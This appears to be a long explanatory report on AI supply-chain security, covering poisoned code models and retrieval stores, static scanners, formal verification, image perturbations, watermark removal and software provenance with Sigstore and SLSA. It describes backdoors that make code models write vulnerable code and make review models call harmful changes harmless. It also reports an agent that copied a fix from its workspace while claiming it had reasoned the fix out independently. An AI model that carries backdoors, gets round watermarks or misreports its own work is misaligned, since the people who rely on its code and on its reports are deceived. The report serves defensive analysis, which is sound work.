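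| Type of flaw | AI-generated scripts like those in training | Real scripts suited to the flaw | Real scripts chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input checks | 94.9% | 90.9% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal | 87.6% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| Operating-system command injection | 93.0% | 80.9% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.0% |

The 95% figure in the top left cell covers one type of flaw, on 800 prompts that an AI generated in the same way as the training data. The original model wrote that flaw for 1.9% of the same prompts, so the attack clearly works, but its success rate depends on the flaw and on the victim's code. Many of the randomly chosen scripts probably gave the model little opportunity to write the flaw.

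The claim about functional benchmarks overstates how well the attack hides. On HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, the original model scored 85.4% and 90.5%. The poisoned version with missing input checks scored 80.0% and 83.6%, and all five poisoned models lost more than six points on MBPP. A buyer who compared a poisoned model with the original could notice the drop, but it would look much like the result of clumsy fine-tuning.

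Instructions to write secure code did not help, and the rate for missing input checks stayed at 94.9%. Further training a smaller poisoned model on 8,000 secure scripts did not help either, as its rate went from 97.6% to 97.8%.

Tran and colleagues used CodeQL both to pick the vulnerable training examples and to count successes, so CodeQL flagged every completion counted in the 95%. A developer who ran the same queries on the finished program should see the same alarms. However, Tran and colleagues report that the attack holds up against CodeShield, another scanner. Their experiment supports scanning a downloaded model's output, preferably with more than one tool, rather than relying on the model's benchmark scores.

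### One poisoned example in a retrieval store

An attacker can also target the example code a model is given, without changing the model itself. In retrieval-augmented code generation, the assistant searches a store of example code for something similar to the request and adds what it finds to the prompt. Anyone who can add to the store can therefore influence what the model writes.

*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that a single poisoned sample made 48% of generated code vulnerable in one pairing, the model CodeLlama with a search component called JINA. Nong and colleagues repeat the figure but credit it to a paper about a defence.

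The 48% is the share of all generated code that contained a vulnerability, including flaws CodeLlama would have written with a clean store, so it does not measure the increase caused by the poisoned sample. In a second, less efficient scenario, with vulnerable examples planted for a fifth of the entries, the same pairing produced vulnerable code about 37% of the time. The poison hardly changed measured quality, but that measure was the output's similarity to a reference solution, which is a weaker check than running tests. Nong and colleagues note that a patch can score well on similarity without fixing the flaw it was meant to fix.

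To isolate the effect of the poison, an experimenter needs a second run with a harmless version of the same example in the store. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) includes this control. It starts with a store of 12,053 functions whose known flaws have been corrected and adds 85 vulnerable ones (65 in Java and 20 in C), about 0.7% of the total. It compares the results with those from a store that received 85 harmless counterparts instead.

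### Scanners and reviewers

A static scanner examines code without running it. Many scanners trace data from places where an outsider can supply it to places where it can do harm. In the download function, `name` comes from the user and reaches `open` unchecked, so a scanner with a rule for path traversal would report it. The main advantage over a test suite is that nobody has to think of `../../etc/passwd` first. A scanner also takes little effort to run on every change.

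However, the scanner reports a pattern, which may not be a usable attack. It raises a false alarm if the program checks `name` somewhere the scanner can't follow, and it misses a real attack if the data takes a route its rules don't describe. Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error but not eliminate them because, by Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide such questions about every other program.

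Nong and colleagues cite a comparison in which memory-flaw detectors found between 0% and 100% of flaws, depending on the category. They also cite a study in which researchers re-examined methods for making models write safer code, using several scanners instead of one and requiring that the code also work. Many of the methods made the original model more than 50% worse, and some of the published gains had depended on the choice of scanner.

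Missing context limits both scanners and people. Nong and colleagues report that in one large benchmark, about one in six known vulnerabilities could not be reliably identified from the code supplied, whatever the method. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines has the same problem.

Human reviewers can ask questions that no scanner rule covers, such as whether users should be able to download these files at all. They also miss things. Human programmers put all 186 SusVibes flaws into real projects. Haynes estimates that generating each verified secure fix with Fable 5.1 costs about $10, but that human review for the whole run costs roughly $7,800, because a reviewer has to read all the patches to find out which are secure. This is a vendor's estimate and will vary with wages and patch length, but reviewers won't have less to read if better models write more working code and a large share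 of it is still insecure.

AI review is the obvious way to save that money. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well a model spots risks, although it tested the model before the code was written. Claude 4 Sonnet had to pick the types of flaw relevant to each task from a list. It picked 7.2 on average, when the typical task had about one, and roughly nine in ten picks were wrong. It still missed a third of the relevant types on tasks it went on to solve securely, and 44% on tasks where its solution worked but was insecure.

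A reviewing model can be poisoned too. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) gives the example of Qodo Merge, a tool whose AI-written summaries help reviewers judge whether a proposed change is safe. If the model behind such a tool had a backdoor, a trigger in the code could make it summarize a harmful change as harmless. Attacks of this type still succeeded at a high rate when less than 0.01% of the training samples were poisoned. Using writing and reviewing models from different suppliers makes a shared backdoor less likely, but the summary still isn't evidence that the change is safe.

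An agent's account of its own work isn't evidence either. In a case Compagna describes, Opus 4.8 was working on Mako, a Python library, when it found a fixed copy of the code elsewhere in its workspace. It wrote that the copy confirmed what it had "reasoned out independently", then copied the solution character for character. The log of its actions contained no earlier draft.

### What a proof covers

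Formal verification can establish that a property holds for every possible input, which tests cannot do. A programmer writes the property as a specification in a logical language. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program satisfies the specification, and a proof checker rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

Suppose the assistant repairs the download function:

```python
def download(name):
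    path = os.path.realpath("/srv/files/" + name)
    if not path.startswith("/srv/files"):
        raise PermissionError
    return open(path, "rb").read()
```

`realpath` resolves every `..` in a path to find where it leads. The new version rejects `../../etc/passwd`, so it passes the extra security test. The assistant also supplies a specification, "for every name, any file returned has a path that begins with `/srv/files`", and a proof. The proof is short because the `if` line enforces this condition directly.

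If a user asks for `../files-private/salaries.csv`, the path resolves to `/srv/files-private/salaries.csv`, which begins with `/srv/files`, so the user gets the salaries. The proof is correct, but the specification is too weak. It should have required the path to begin with `/srv/files/`, including the final slash. Even this stronger version is incomplete, because a function that refuses every request satisfies it. A second clause has to require that users get the files they are entitled to.

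The guarantee also depends on the checker and the proof's assumptions. A checker with a bug may accept a false proof, so designers of tools such as Lean keep the part that does the final checking small. Lean also lets an author leave a step unproved by writing `sorry`, so a recipient should confirm that no such gaps remain. For the download function, a proof would normally assume that the disk does not change between the `if` line and the `open` line. The theorem therefore does not cover an attacker who can swap a file for a link to another file between those two lines.

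This arrangement is still attractive for AI-written code because a sound checker rejects a bad proof, whether its author was dishonest or careless. That protects the recipient even from the poisoned code model, provided the specification rules out the flaw the model was trained to write. The recipient can read a specification of a few lines and leave the program itself to the checker. But if the same AI writes the specification, those few lines need the most careful reading, because a weak statement is easier to prove than a strong one.

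One of the SusVibes tasks shows how a reasonable specification can miss an attack. The task was to write `verify_password()` for Django, a widely used web framework. The function compares a password with the stored record and returns yes or no. The secure version runs a fake comparison when there is no usable password, so that the answer takes about as long as usual. The code from Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent returned "no" immediately in that case, so an attacker could measure the difference in response time and work out which usernames existed.

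A specification that the function returns "yes" exactly when the password matches would accept both versions, because both return correct answers. To exclude the agent's version, the specification would also have to cover how long the function takes, and its author would have to know that response times can reveal usernames.

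## Why do accuracy and quality scores miss perturbations that were added to media or removed from it?

Pictures, sound and video leave more room for hidden changes than code does. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel, and most people won't notice if somebody shifts every one of them by two or three percent. Engineers call such a change a perturbation if people can't see it but a model or a detector reacts to it. People add perturbations for different reasons:

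- An adversarial perturbation makes a classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, give a wrong answer.
- A protective perturbation makes a picture a bad training example. Artists add one before publishing their work, usually with the free tools Glaze or Nightshade. Researchers also make "unlearnable examples", from which a model learns the perturbation instead of the picture's content.
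- A watermark lets an AI company recognise its own models' output.

Suppose the company that bought `labels.csv` now buys 100,000 illustrations to train an image model. It wants to know whether any of them contain perturbations, and whether anyone removed perturbations before the sale. It can look at the pictures, score their quality with a program, and test a model trained on them, but the pictures can pass all three checks even if perturbations were added or removed.

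### The size of a change and its pattern

Many quality scores compare a picture with its original and average the differences over all the pixels. The average depends on how big the changes are, while a detector reacts mainly to their pattern.

A simple detector could take a picture's 786,432 pixel values, on a scale from -1 to 1, multiply each by a secret +1 or -1, and add up the results. Somebody who knows the secret signs can shift each value by 0.06 in the matching direction, which raises the total by about 47,000. Shifting each value up or down at random by the same amount typically moves the total by about 53. Both altered pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, so they get the same quality score, but one change has nearly 900 times the effect of the other on the detector's total. Real classifiers and detectors do more than add, but they also combine many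 pixels, so small coordinated changes can have a large combined effect.

Newer quality measures, such as LPIPS, compare the features that a neural network extracts from two pictures, which matches human judgment more closely. This makes them better at confirming that the pictures look alike, but pictures can look alike even when a perturbation has been added to or removed from one of them. The measures also need the original for comparison, which a buyer usually doesn't have.

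### Adding noise and taking it away

Purification removes perturbations without knowing their pattern. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a version called DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures step by step. DiffPure first adds noise to the picture `x`:

`x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise`

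The noise is a random number for each pixel value, typically around 1 in size, and `a` sets how much of the picture remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise from `x_t`.

At `a` = 0.9, close to DiffPure's setting for small photographs, the picture keeps about 95% of its amplitude (√0.9) and the noise has a size of about 0.32 (√0.1). In the usual tests, an attacker may change each value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, or about 0.06 on this scale, so the noise is about five times as large as the perturbation. Outlines and large areas of colour survive because they have strong contrast and cover many pixels. The model fills in the fine detail from what it has learned about ordinary pictures, which seldom contain the perturbation.

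The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation without destroying the content. Raising DiffPure's noise setting from 0.075 to 0.1 cut a classifier's accuracy on clean pictures from 91.0% to 89.0%.

Nie and colleagues used purification to protect classifiers, but the same procedure can strip an artist's protection or an AI company's watermark. A model trained on illustrations with working Nightshade perturbations should score worse than one trained on the same illustrations after purification. A company that chooses training data by this score may therefore prefer the set whose seller removed the protection the artists had added.

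### Accuracy behind a purifier

Researchers measure how well a purifier defends a classifier by perturbing the test pictures and counting how many the classifier still gets right. The result, called robust accuracy, depends on the attack as much as on the defence.

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on 512 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. This was more than five percentage points above the best comparable earlier method. Their attack had full access to the defence, but it had to calculate how each pixel affected the final answer through a long series of denoising steps. Calculating this exactly needed too much memory, so they used a numerical approximation.

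Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the shortcut used in earlier attacks with a shorter imitation of the denoising process that they could calculate directly. In their tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 74.38% to 46.84%, and that of a similar purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. A third defence, SODEF, which does not use diffusion, scored 49.28%, lower than the 53.69% of the classifier with no defence. The defences and the limit on the perturbation were the same as before, so the earlier scores had mostly measured how poorly the attacks fitted the defences.

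Researchers later designed more attacks against purifiers, including *DiffAttack* (2023) and DiffBreak (2025). DiffBreak makes broad, smooth changes. Averaging over a block of 10 by 10 pixels reduces noise of 0.32 to about 0.03, so a shift of 0.06 across the whole block still stands out. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0% against DiffBreak, in a test that used only 64 pictures, repeated three times. DiffBreak limits how different a picture may look instead of how much each pixel may change, so this score isn't directly comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.84%. Newer purifiers, including the one *TARO* proposes, did much better. But DiffPure's first score also looked good, so researchers without a stake in the newer purifiers still need to test attacks on them.

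### Protections that come off

According to the LightShed project's website, users have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times. Glaze makes it harder for a model to learn an artist's style. Nightshade is designed to damage the model by teaching it to connect the style with unrelated concepts.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these protections hold. Anyone can run the tools, so the team could produce as many protected pictures as it liked and train a model to recognise what the tools add. The model flagged 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and no unprotected ones, and could then remove the perturbation. It also worked on Glaze and other tools. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this to the perturbations' regular structure, which makes them easier to learn than the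 pictures underneath.

An honest buyer could use such a detector to find and exclude the protected pictures, but it would not help if the seller had already removed the protective perturbations.

Removing a protective perturbation no longer requires a purpose-built tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports eight case studies in which general-purpose image-editing models, not adapted to any particular protection, defeated six schemes, including watermarks and protections against deepfakes and style imitation. The images remained useful to an attacker. In the four case studies that compared them with specialised removers, including LightShed, the general-purpose models did better. More capable models also removed more of the protection.

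Pleimling and colleagues tried to build protections that anticipated their attack, but failed with two schemes. They think changes to a picture's broader structure are more promising than changes to its fine detail, though a much simpler edit defeated the one watermark of this kind they examined. Artists are at a further disadvantage because they can protect a picture only once. After they publish it, anyone can keep a copy and wait for a better tool for removing the protection.

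### How a watermark detector decides

A watermark can hide a secret string of 100 random bits in a picture. The detector reads 100 bits from any picture and scores it by how many match the secret string. An unmarked picture matches about 50 by chance, while a freshly marked one might match 98. If the detector flags pictures with at least 66 matches, its false-positive rate, the chance of flagging an unmarked picture, is about 1 in 1,100. Lowering the threshold to 62 raises that rate to about 1%, but the detector also catches more marked pictures that have been compressed or cropped.

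The secret key makes this calculation possible because a random key matches an unrelated picture only by chance. Programs that try to recognise AI-generated pictures without a watermark have no such guarantee. Practical systems also measure the false-alarm rate. *SERUM* (2026), for example, evaluates a watermark on 5,000 marked and 5,000 unmarked pictures, where a 1% rate allows 50 false alarms. It sets a separate threshold for each kind of edit, which makes the results look better than they would in practice, since a real verifier seldom knows how a picture has been edited.

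Google has the largest watermarking deployment with a detailed public description. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system had marked over ten billion images and video frames. The paper tests detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It also distinguishes provenance from AI detection, because knowing that some model made a picture does not show which one.

A missing watermark proves little about where a picture came from, because the picture may come from a camera or from a generator that adds no watermark, or somebody may have removed the watermark. UnMarker, a watermark remover published in 2025, works on the finished picture without needing to query the detector. Pleimling and colleagues report that general image models outperform it. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes a watermark meant to withstand UnMarker.

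### Can any watermark hold?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that better design will not solve the problem. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without clearly damaging the output. A weak watermark has to survive only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible, even if the key is secret, when the attacker has two things:

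- a way to judge whether an altered output is still as good a response to the original prompt
- a way to make small random changes that keep the quality reasonably often and that, over many repetitions, can lead from one good output to any other

The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the quality holds, and repeats. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the starting point or the secret key. The detector will then flag it no more often than it flags an unrelated picture, so with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. A designer can't fix this by raising that rate, because false alarms would make the detector useless.

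Zhang and colleagues removed three text watermarks and two image watermarks in this way, with minor loss of quality. But the proof only requires the result to match the original's quality, so the content may differ. Such a result suits a student who needs any decent essay on a topic, but not a seller who wants to pass off a particular illustration.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested two assumptions behind attacks on text watermarks: that repeated edits erase traces of the original, and that automatic judges can reliably tell whether quality has survived. They altered texts up to 1,000 times and asked language models which of two originals each had come from. In each of 4,555 tests, at least one model identified the correct original. The best automatic judge of quality scored only about 77% against human judgments. The attack removed the watermark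 in 26% of cases, or about 10% when counting only those where people confirmed that the quality had survived.

This weakens the practical claim but does not refute the theorem. A text can also lose its watermark while keeping other traces of its origin. The experiment did not cover images, and Zhang and colleagues expected attacks to get easier as models improved, which models have since done. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. That may be enough for labelling the output of people who aren't trying to hide anything.

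### Traces of the removal

Removing a watermark can also leave detectable traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) point out in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* that an attacker wants the picture to pass as ordinary, which takes more than evading the watermark detector. They trained a separate detector for each of six removers, including UnMarker, on clean pictures and pictures the remover had processed. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, every detector caught at least 99% of the processed pictures. A single detector for all six caught 97.62%.

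They then checked 750 outputs from five of the removers, one picture at a time. Only one had lost its watermark, stayed close enough to the original and escaped the trace detector. Separate averages would have hidden this, because a remover that erases the watermark from half the pictures and preserves the quality of only the other half scores 50% on both tests without succeeding on any picture. Benchmarks such as *WARP* (2026) now evaluate quality and robustness together, but a trace test is also needed.

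Each detector was trained on examples from the remover it was meant to detect, and Goonatilake and Ateniese do not claim that the detectors would work on an unfamiliar one. The six removers did not include the general image models that Pleimling and colleagues used. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that, under idealised assumptions, a remover could leave no trace. Even when there is a trace, it shows only that somebody ran the picture through a remover. With the type of cryptographic watermark they studied, nobody without the key can tell whether the picture had a watermark in the first place.

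### What the buyer can learn from the files

The company can search its 100,000 illustrations for Nightshade with a detector like LightShed's. It can also look for AI companies' watermarks if those companies give it access to their detectors. When Gowal and colleagues wrote, Google offered its detector only to trusted testers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the company should expect about 100 false alarms even if none of the illustrations carries a watermark.

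Removed perturbations are harder to find. Suppose 500 of the company's 100,000 illustrations have been through a known remover, and its trace detector catches 99% of such pictures with a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector would flag 495 of the 500 and 995 of the others, so only about one flag in three would be correct. The total number of flags is more informative than any single flag, because this set would produce 1,490 and an untouched set of the same size only about 1,000.

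That inference works only if the false-positive rate is 1% for illustrations of this kind. If it is 1.5%, an untouched set would produce about 1,500 flags, and the company would accuse an honest seller. To measure the rate, the company needs similar illustrations that it knows nobody has purified. It can't tell this from the pixels, so it needs a record of where at least some of the pictures came from.

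A record made at the source would also save the company much of the investigation. If each artist signed a digest of the finished picture before releasing it, a picture purified by any method, even an unknown one, would no longer match the digest. Harmless resizing would also cause a mismatch, so the seller would have to record every processing step too. The record could state whether the artist agreed to AI training, which no detector can determine from the picture. The record has to stay attached to the file or be retrievable, and a watermark can help by pointing to it. An artist who signs only after the picture has circulated can still vouch for their own copy, but the signature won't show which of the other copies came first.

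## How is software signed and its build attested?

Software projects can automatically produce a record made at the source, which the buyer of illustrations lacked. This is possible because the platform that builds a package can also record what it did and sign the record.

Suppose the company's spam filter uses `mailtidy`, an imaginary open-source package that strips the formatting from emails. Its maintainer, Ana, keeps the code on GitHub and publishes the package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. She has just fixed a bug, and the company wants to know whether the file it installs came from her code.

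### From a commit to a signed record

Ana saves the fix as a commit, a snapshot of the project. Git, the version-control program, identifies each commit by a digest that covers the files and the previous commit's identifier, so changing an old commit changes the identifiers of all later ones. A colleague reviews the fix, and Ana tags the commit `v2.1.0`. The tag starts a workflow, a script in the repository that GitHub runs on a fresh machine. The workflow fetches the commit, installs the build tools and builds the package `mailtidy-2.1.0.tgz`.

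Next, the workflow signs a statement about that file. It could use a private key that Ana had stored in GitHub's settings, but a thief could copy it. Sigstore replaces the stored key with one that exists only briefly. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, outlines the process, which for `mailtidy` goes like this:

1. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token, a short message in which GitHub states, under its own signature, which repository, workflow file and tag are running.
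2. The workflow generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority.
3. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's name. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The workflow signs its statement and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature. A signed timestamp, from the log or a separate service, shows that the certificate was still valid at the time, so users can check the signature years later.

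Ana no longer has a signing key to lose, but the company now has to trust GitHub to issue accurate tokens and Fulcio to check them. Anyone who can make Ana's workflow run their own commands can also get a signature in the workflow's name.

The signed statement follows the in-toto layout described in the first section, with the digest of `mailtidy-2.1.0.tgz` as its subject. An envelope holds the statement, a label for its format and one or more signatures. Each signature covers both the label and the statement, so an attacker cannot present the signed statement to a program as a different kind of document.

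### Uploading without a stored password

The workflow also has to prove to npm that it is allowed to publish `mailtidy`. Traditionally it would use an access token, a long password that Ana creates once and stores, but these tokens sometimes leak. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks on npm and PyPI (the main registry for Python) in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. In six of them, the attacker had only a publishing token.

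With trusted publishing, Ana instead tells npm once which repository and workflow file may publish the package. At each release, the workflow sends npm an identity token from GitHub and receives short-lived permission to upload. PyPI and crates.io, the Rust registry, also offer trusted publishing.

Setting up a trusted publisher doesn't by itself disable the old tokens. npm and crates.io let a project refuse all token uploads, and 18 of the 26 crates with a trusted publisher in Santos-Grueiro's samples did so. In his reconstructed attacks, that setting would have stopped the 20 malicious releases that attackers published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 that came from a hijacked account, because whoever controls the account can change the setting.

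Trusted publishing controls who may upload a package, and provenance describes how it was built. npm has supported signed provenance since 2023. PyPI adopted attestations in 2024 under the design document PEP 740, but its usual kind, the publish attestation, ties a file to the workflow that uploaded it without describing the build. The publish attestation would still be accurate if Ana had built the file on her laptop and her workflow had only fetched and uploaded it.

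### Reading a provenance record

Here is a shortened provenance record for `mailtidy`. Real records are longer and have full web addresses in place of most of these names.

```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "mailtidy 2.1.0",
    "digest": {"sha512": "9f2c...e1"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "GitHub Actions workflow",
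      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "ana/mailtidy",
        "workflow": "release.yml",
        "ref": "refs/tags/v2.1.0"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "name": "ana/mailtidy",
        "digest": {"gitCommit": "4b71...0c"}
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "GitHub-hosted runner"}
    }
  }
}
```

The `externalParameters` are what the person or system that started the build chose, and `resolvedDependencies` lists what the build fetched, in this case only Ana's commit. The company checks the record in four steps, adapted here from SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification.

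The company computes the SHA-512 digest of the file it downloaded and compares it with the one under `subject`. If the file was swapped, the digests won't match and the check fails.

**The company checks the signature and the log entry.** The signature on the envelope must verify with the key in the certificate, Fulcio must have issued the certificate, the timestamp must fall within the certificate's ten-minute validity period, and Rekor must hold the entry. At this point the company knows only that some GitHub workflow made this statement about this file. An attacker can copy Ana's code into their own repository, add malware, run a workflow there and pass both checks so far.

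**The company compares the source and the builder with the ones it expects**, which are `ana/mailtidy`, `release.yml` and a GitHub-hosted machine. The attacker's record lists a different repository, so the check fails. SLSA recommends rejecting any record with external parameters that the checking program doesn't recognise, since an unfamiliar setting could change what the build does.

The company **applies a policy** that sets which builders it accepts, whether a release may come from a test branch, and what to do with a package that has no provenance record. The last decision matters a lot. In 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, without provenance (Schmid, Gaspar and colleagues, 2026, *Software Supply Chain Smells*). A program that checks provenance only when it finds some would have let them through.

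### Where the expected values come from

The third step works only if the company already knows which repository `mailtidy` should come from. SLSA describes three ways to find out. The company can accept the first version it sees and raise an alarm if a later one differs, which doesn't help if the first version was bad. Ana can publish the expected values somewhere an attacker can't easily edit them. Or the package's name can identify the repository, as in the Go language, where the name is the repository's address.

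A program that accepts the first version and watches for changes would raise too many alarms if it compared the signer's full name. The certificate includes the tag as well as the repository in that name, so it changes between `v2.1.0` and `v2.1.1` even if nothing else does. Among 165 packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases, Santos-Grueiro found that comparing the full name raised at least one alarm for 75.8%, and ignoring the tag or branch cut this to 13.9%. He suggests fixing the repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and checking branch names only for projects that maintain several versions on separate branches.

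McCann raises a different problem, called dependency confusion. A company has a private package called `utils`, an attacker publishes a public one with the same name and a higher version number, and the company's build system picks the public one. McCann notes that a Sigstore signature is the same whichever registry the file came from, and so proposes that every registry sign what it distributes. But a company that expects `utils` to come from its own repository would reject the attacker's package at the third step anyway, so the problem mainly affects companies that haven't written down what they expect.

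### What the SLSA levels mean

A record with all the right names is only as reliable as the platform that wrote it, and SLSA grades that reliability in levels. SLSA (2025) released the current version, 1.2, in November 2025, with a Build track and a new Source track. Many articles, including McCann's, still describe a single scale that ends at Level 4. SLSA dropped that scale in version 1.0, so "SLSA Level 3" can be ambiguous without a track name.

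The table condenses the levels from SLSA's *Build* and SLSA's *Source* pages.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be incomplete or unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Someone altering the package or record after the build |
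| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing secret away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build, for example by an insider or another customer of the platform |
| Source L1 | The project uses version control | Confusion over which version of the code somebody means |
| Source L2 | Nobody can rewrite the history, and the hosting platform records who changed what and when | Someone quietly replacing old code or hiding a change |
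| Source L3 | The platform enforces the project's own rules on its protected branches without a break | Changes that skip a required check, such as a test |
| Source L4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | A single malicious insider or hijacked account |

For Ana, the important difference is between Build L2 and L3. Suppose one of her build tools contains malware. At L2, the malware may be able to reach the workflow's signing credentials and produce a false record in the workflow's name. At L3, the platform signs the record where the malware can't reach, so the record stays accurate. The malware can still alter the package, though, and the record will then show how a bad package was built.

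SLSA also states that Build L3 does not cover a compromise of the platform itself. Each company therefore keeps a list of the platforms it trusts and the highest level it accepts for each, so it may treat a platform advertised as L3 as only L2.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI coding agent's approval can't count as one of the two that Source L4 requires. A project may grant an exception to a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, but only if nobody can influence its identity or code on their own. A coding agent that takes instructions from a text prompt seems unlikely to meet that condition.

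A level applies to one package, not to its dependencies. `mailtidy` could reach Build L3 and still include components with no provenance. Schmid and colleagues cite an estimate that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

### Rebuilding the package to check the record

The company can also check the platform's account by building the package on its own machine from the commit named in the record and comparing the two files.

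In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to automatically rebuild 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, the registry for Ruby. They used public information and each language's standard build commands, and ignored harmless differences such as timestamps. For packages without provenance, they first had to guess the right commit. When a build produced a package, it matched the published one 52.9% of the time on npm and 87.4% on crates.io.

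Packages with provenance had a higher share of successful matches, at 73.2% on npm, but the record itself accounted for little of the difference. When Solarin and colleagues hid the record and had the program infer the commit for the same packages, the share fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and on RubyGems it rose slightly. Projects that publish provenance apparently also tend to have tidier builds.

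Most provenance records leave out too much for a reliable rebuild. In one case, the original build used version 3.2.3 of a tool called Cython and the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generated different code. In others, the workflow edited the source and saved a new commit before publishing, but the provenance listed the commit that started the workflow. Rerunning the project's real workflow improved the outcome for only five of the 210 packages in a trial.

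If a rebuilt package matches the published one, that is good evidence that nobody inserted anything during the build, unless both builds used the same compromised tool. A mismatch is currently weak evidence of tampering, because more than a quarter of npm packages with provenance fail to match, probably mostly for harmless reasons. Rebuilding also can't detect malicious code that somebody committed to the repository, because both builds will include it.

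### The list of ingredients

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components a program contains. The company's SBOM for its spam filter would list `mailtidy 2.1.0` and the other packages with their versions, and often their licences and digests, in a standard format such as SPDX or CycloneDX. If somebody finds a flaw in `mailtidy`, the company can search its SBOMs to see which products are affected.

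An SBOM lists a program's components but doesn't show how they were built into the program. Suppose the spam filter is built twice from the same 40 packages, once on a clean machine and once on a machine where an intruder's program adds a few lines during compilation. A tool that generates the SBOM from the project's dependency list will produce the same 40 entries for both builds. SLSA compares an SBOM to a food label, and its own rules to the hygiene standards and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable.

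The `resolvedDependencies` in a provenance record look similar to an SBOM but serve a different purpose. They can include a compiler that the build used but that isn't part of the product, and the list may be incomplete. A company that wants both kinds of information needs both documents, and it can also ask its supplier to sign the SBOM as an attestation tied to the product's digest.

### How many packages have records, and who checks them

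The share of packages with provenance evidence depends heavily on which packages one counts. Solarin and colleagues found such evidence for the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in the four registries, depending on the registry. For crates.io, which has no attestations, they counted trusted publishing instead. Santos-Grueiro found signed provenance for 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, with a little over 110 packages in each group.

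Both results can be right. Registries contain many packages that nobody has updated for years, and Santos-Grueiro included only those with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. In one of his samples, about half of the popular candidates and 14% of the random ones met that condition. His figures describe packages under active development, and he cautions that they are not registry-wide rates.

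He collected 1,181 packages in four samples from five registries. The table covers the first three samples, with 815 packages.

| Registry | Evidence | How common |
|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | Signed provenance | 43% of packages |
| PyPI (Python) | Signed attestation | 40% of packages |
| crates.io (Rust) | Record of trusted publishing, with no attestation | 13% of packages |
| Maven Central (Java) | Signature with a conventional long-lived key | 99% of packages |
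| Maven Central (Java) | Sigstore signature | 0.1% of releases |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | Sigstore signature | 5.9% of releases |

Maven Central's 99% signing rate shows what a registry can achieve by requiring a signature for every file, though these signatures come without provenance.

Much less is known about how provenance is checked. Several tools can verify a record, including GitHub's `gh`, Sigstore's `cosign` and SLSA's `slsa-verifier`, but Santos-Grueiro did not count how many tools check provenance or how many people run them. He did study one check in detail, an optional setting in pnpm, a program that installs npm packages. The setting, available since November 2025, makes pnpm refuse a release if its evidence is weaker than that of an earlier release. pnpm ranks a trusted publisher highest, then provenance, then no evidence. Santos-Grueiro found the setting in 4,516 public GitHub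 repositories, a lower bound because he couldn't search private ones.

The pnpm setting can also block legitimate releases. It blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 14 of those failures came from one release, `semver` 6.3.1. The `semver` project had fixed a security flaw in version 7 and published the fix with provenance. A month later, in July 2023, a maintainer added the same fix to the older version 6 by hand, without provenance, so pnpm reports it as a possible takeover. Users have made an exception for that release in 994 repositories.

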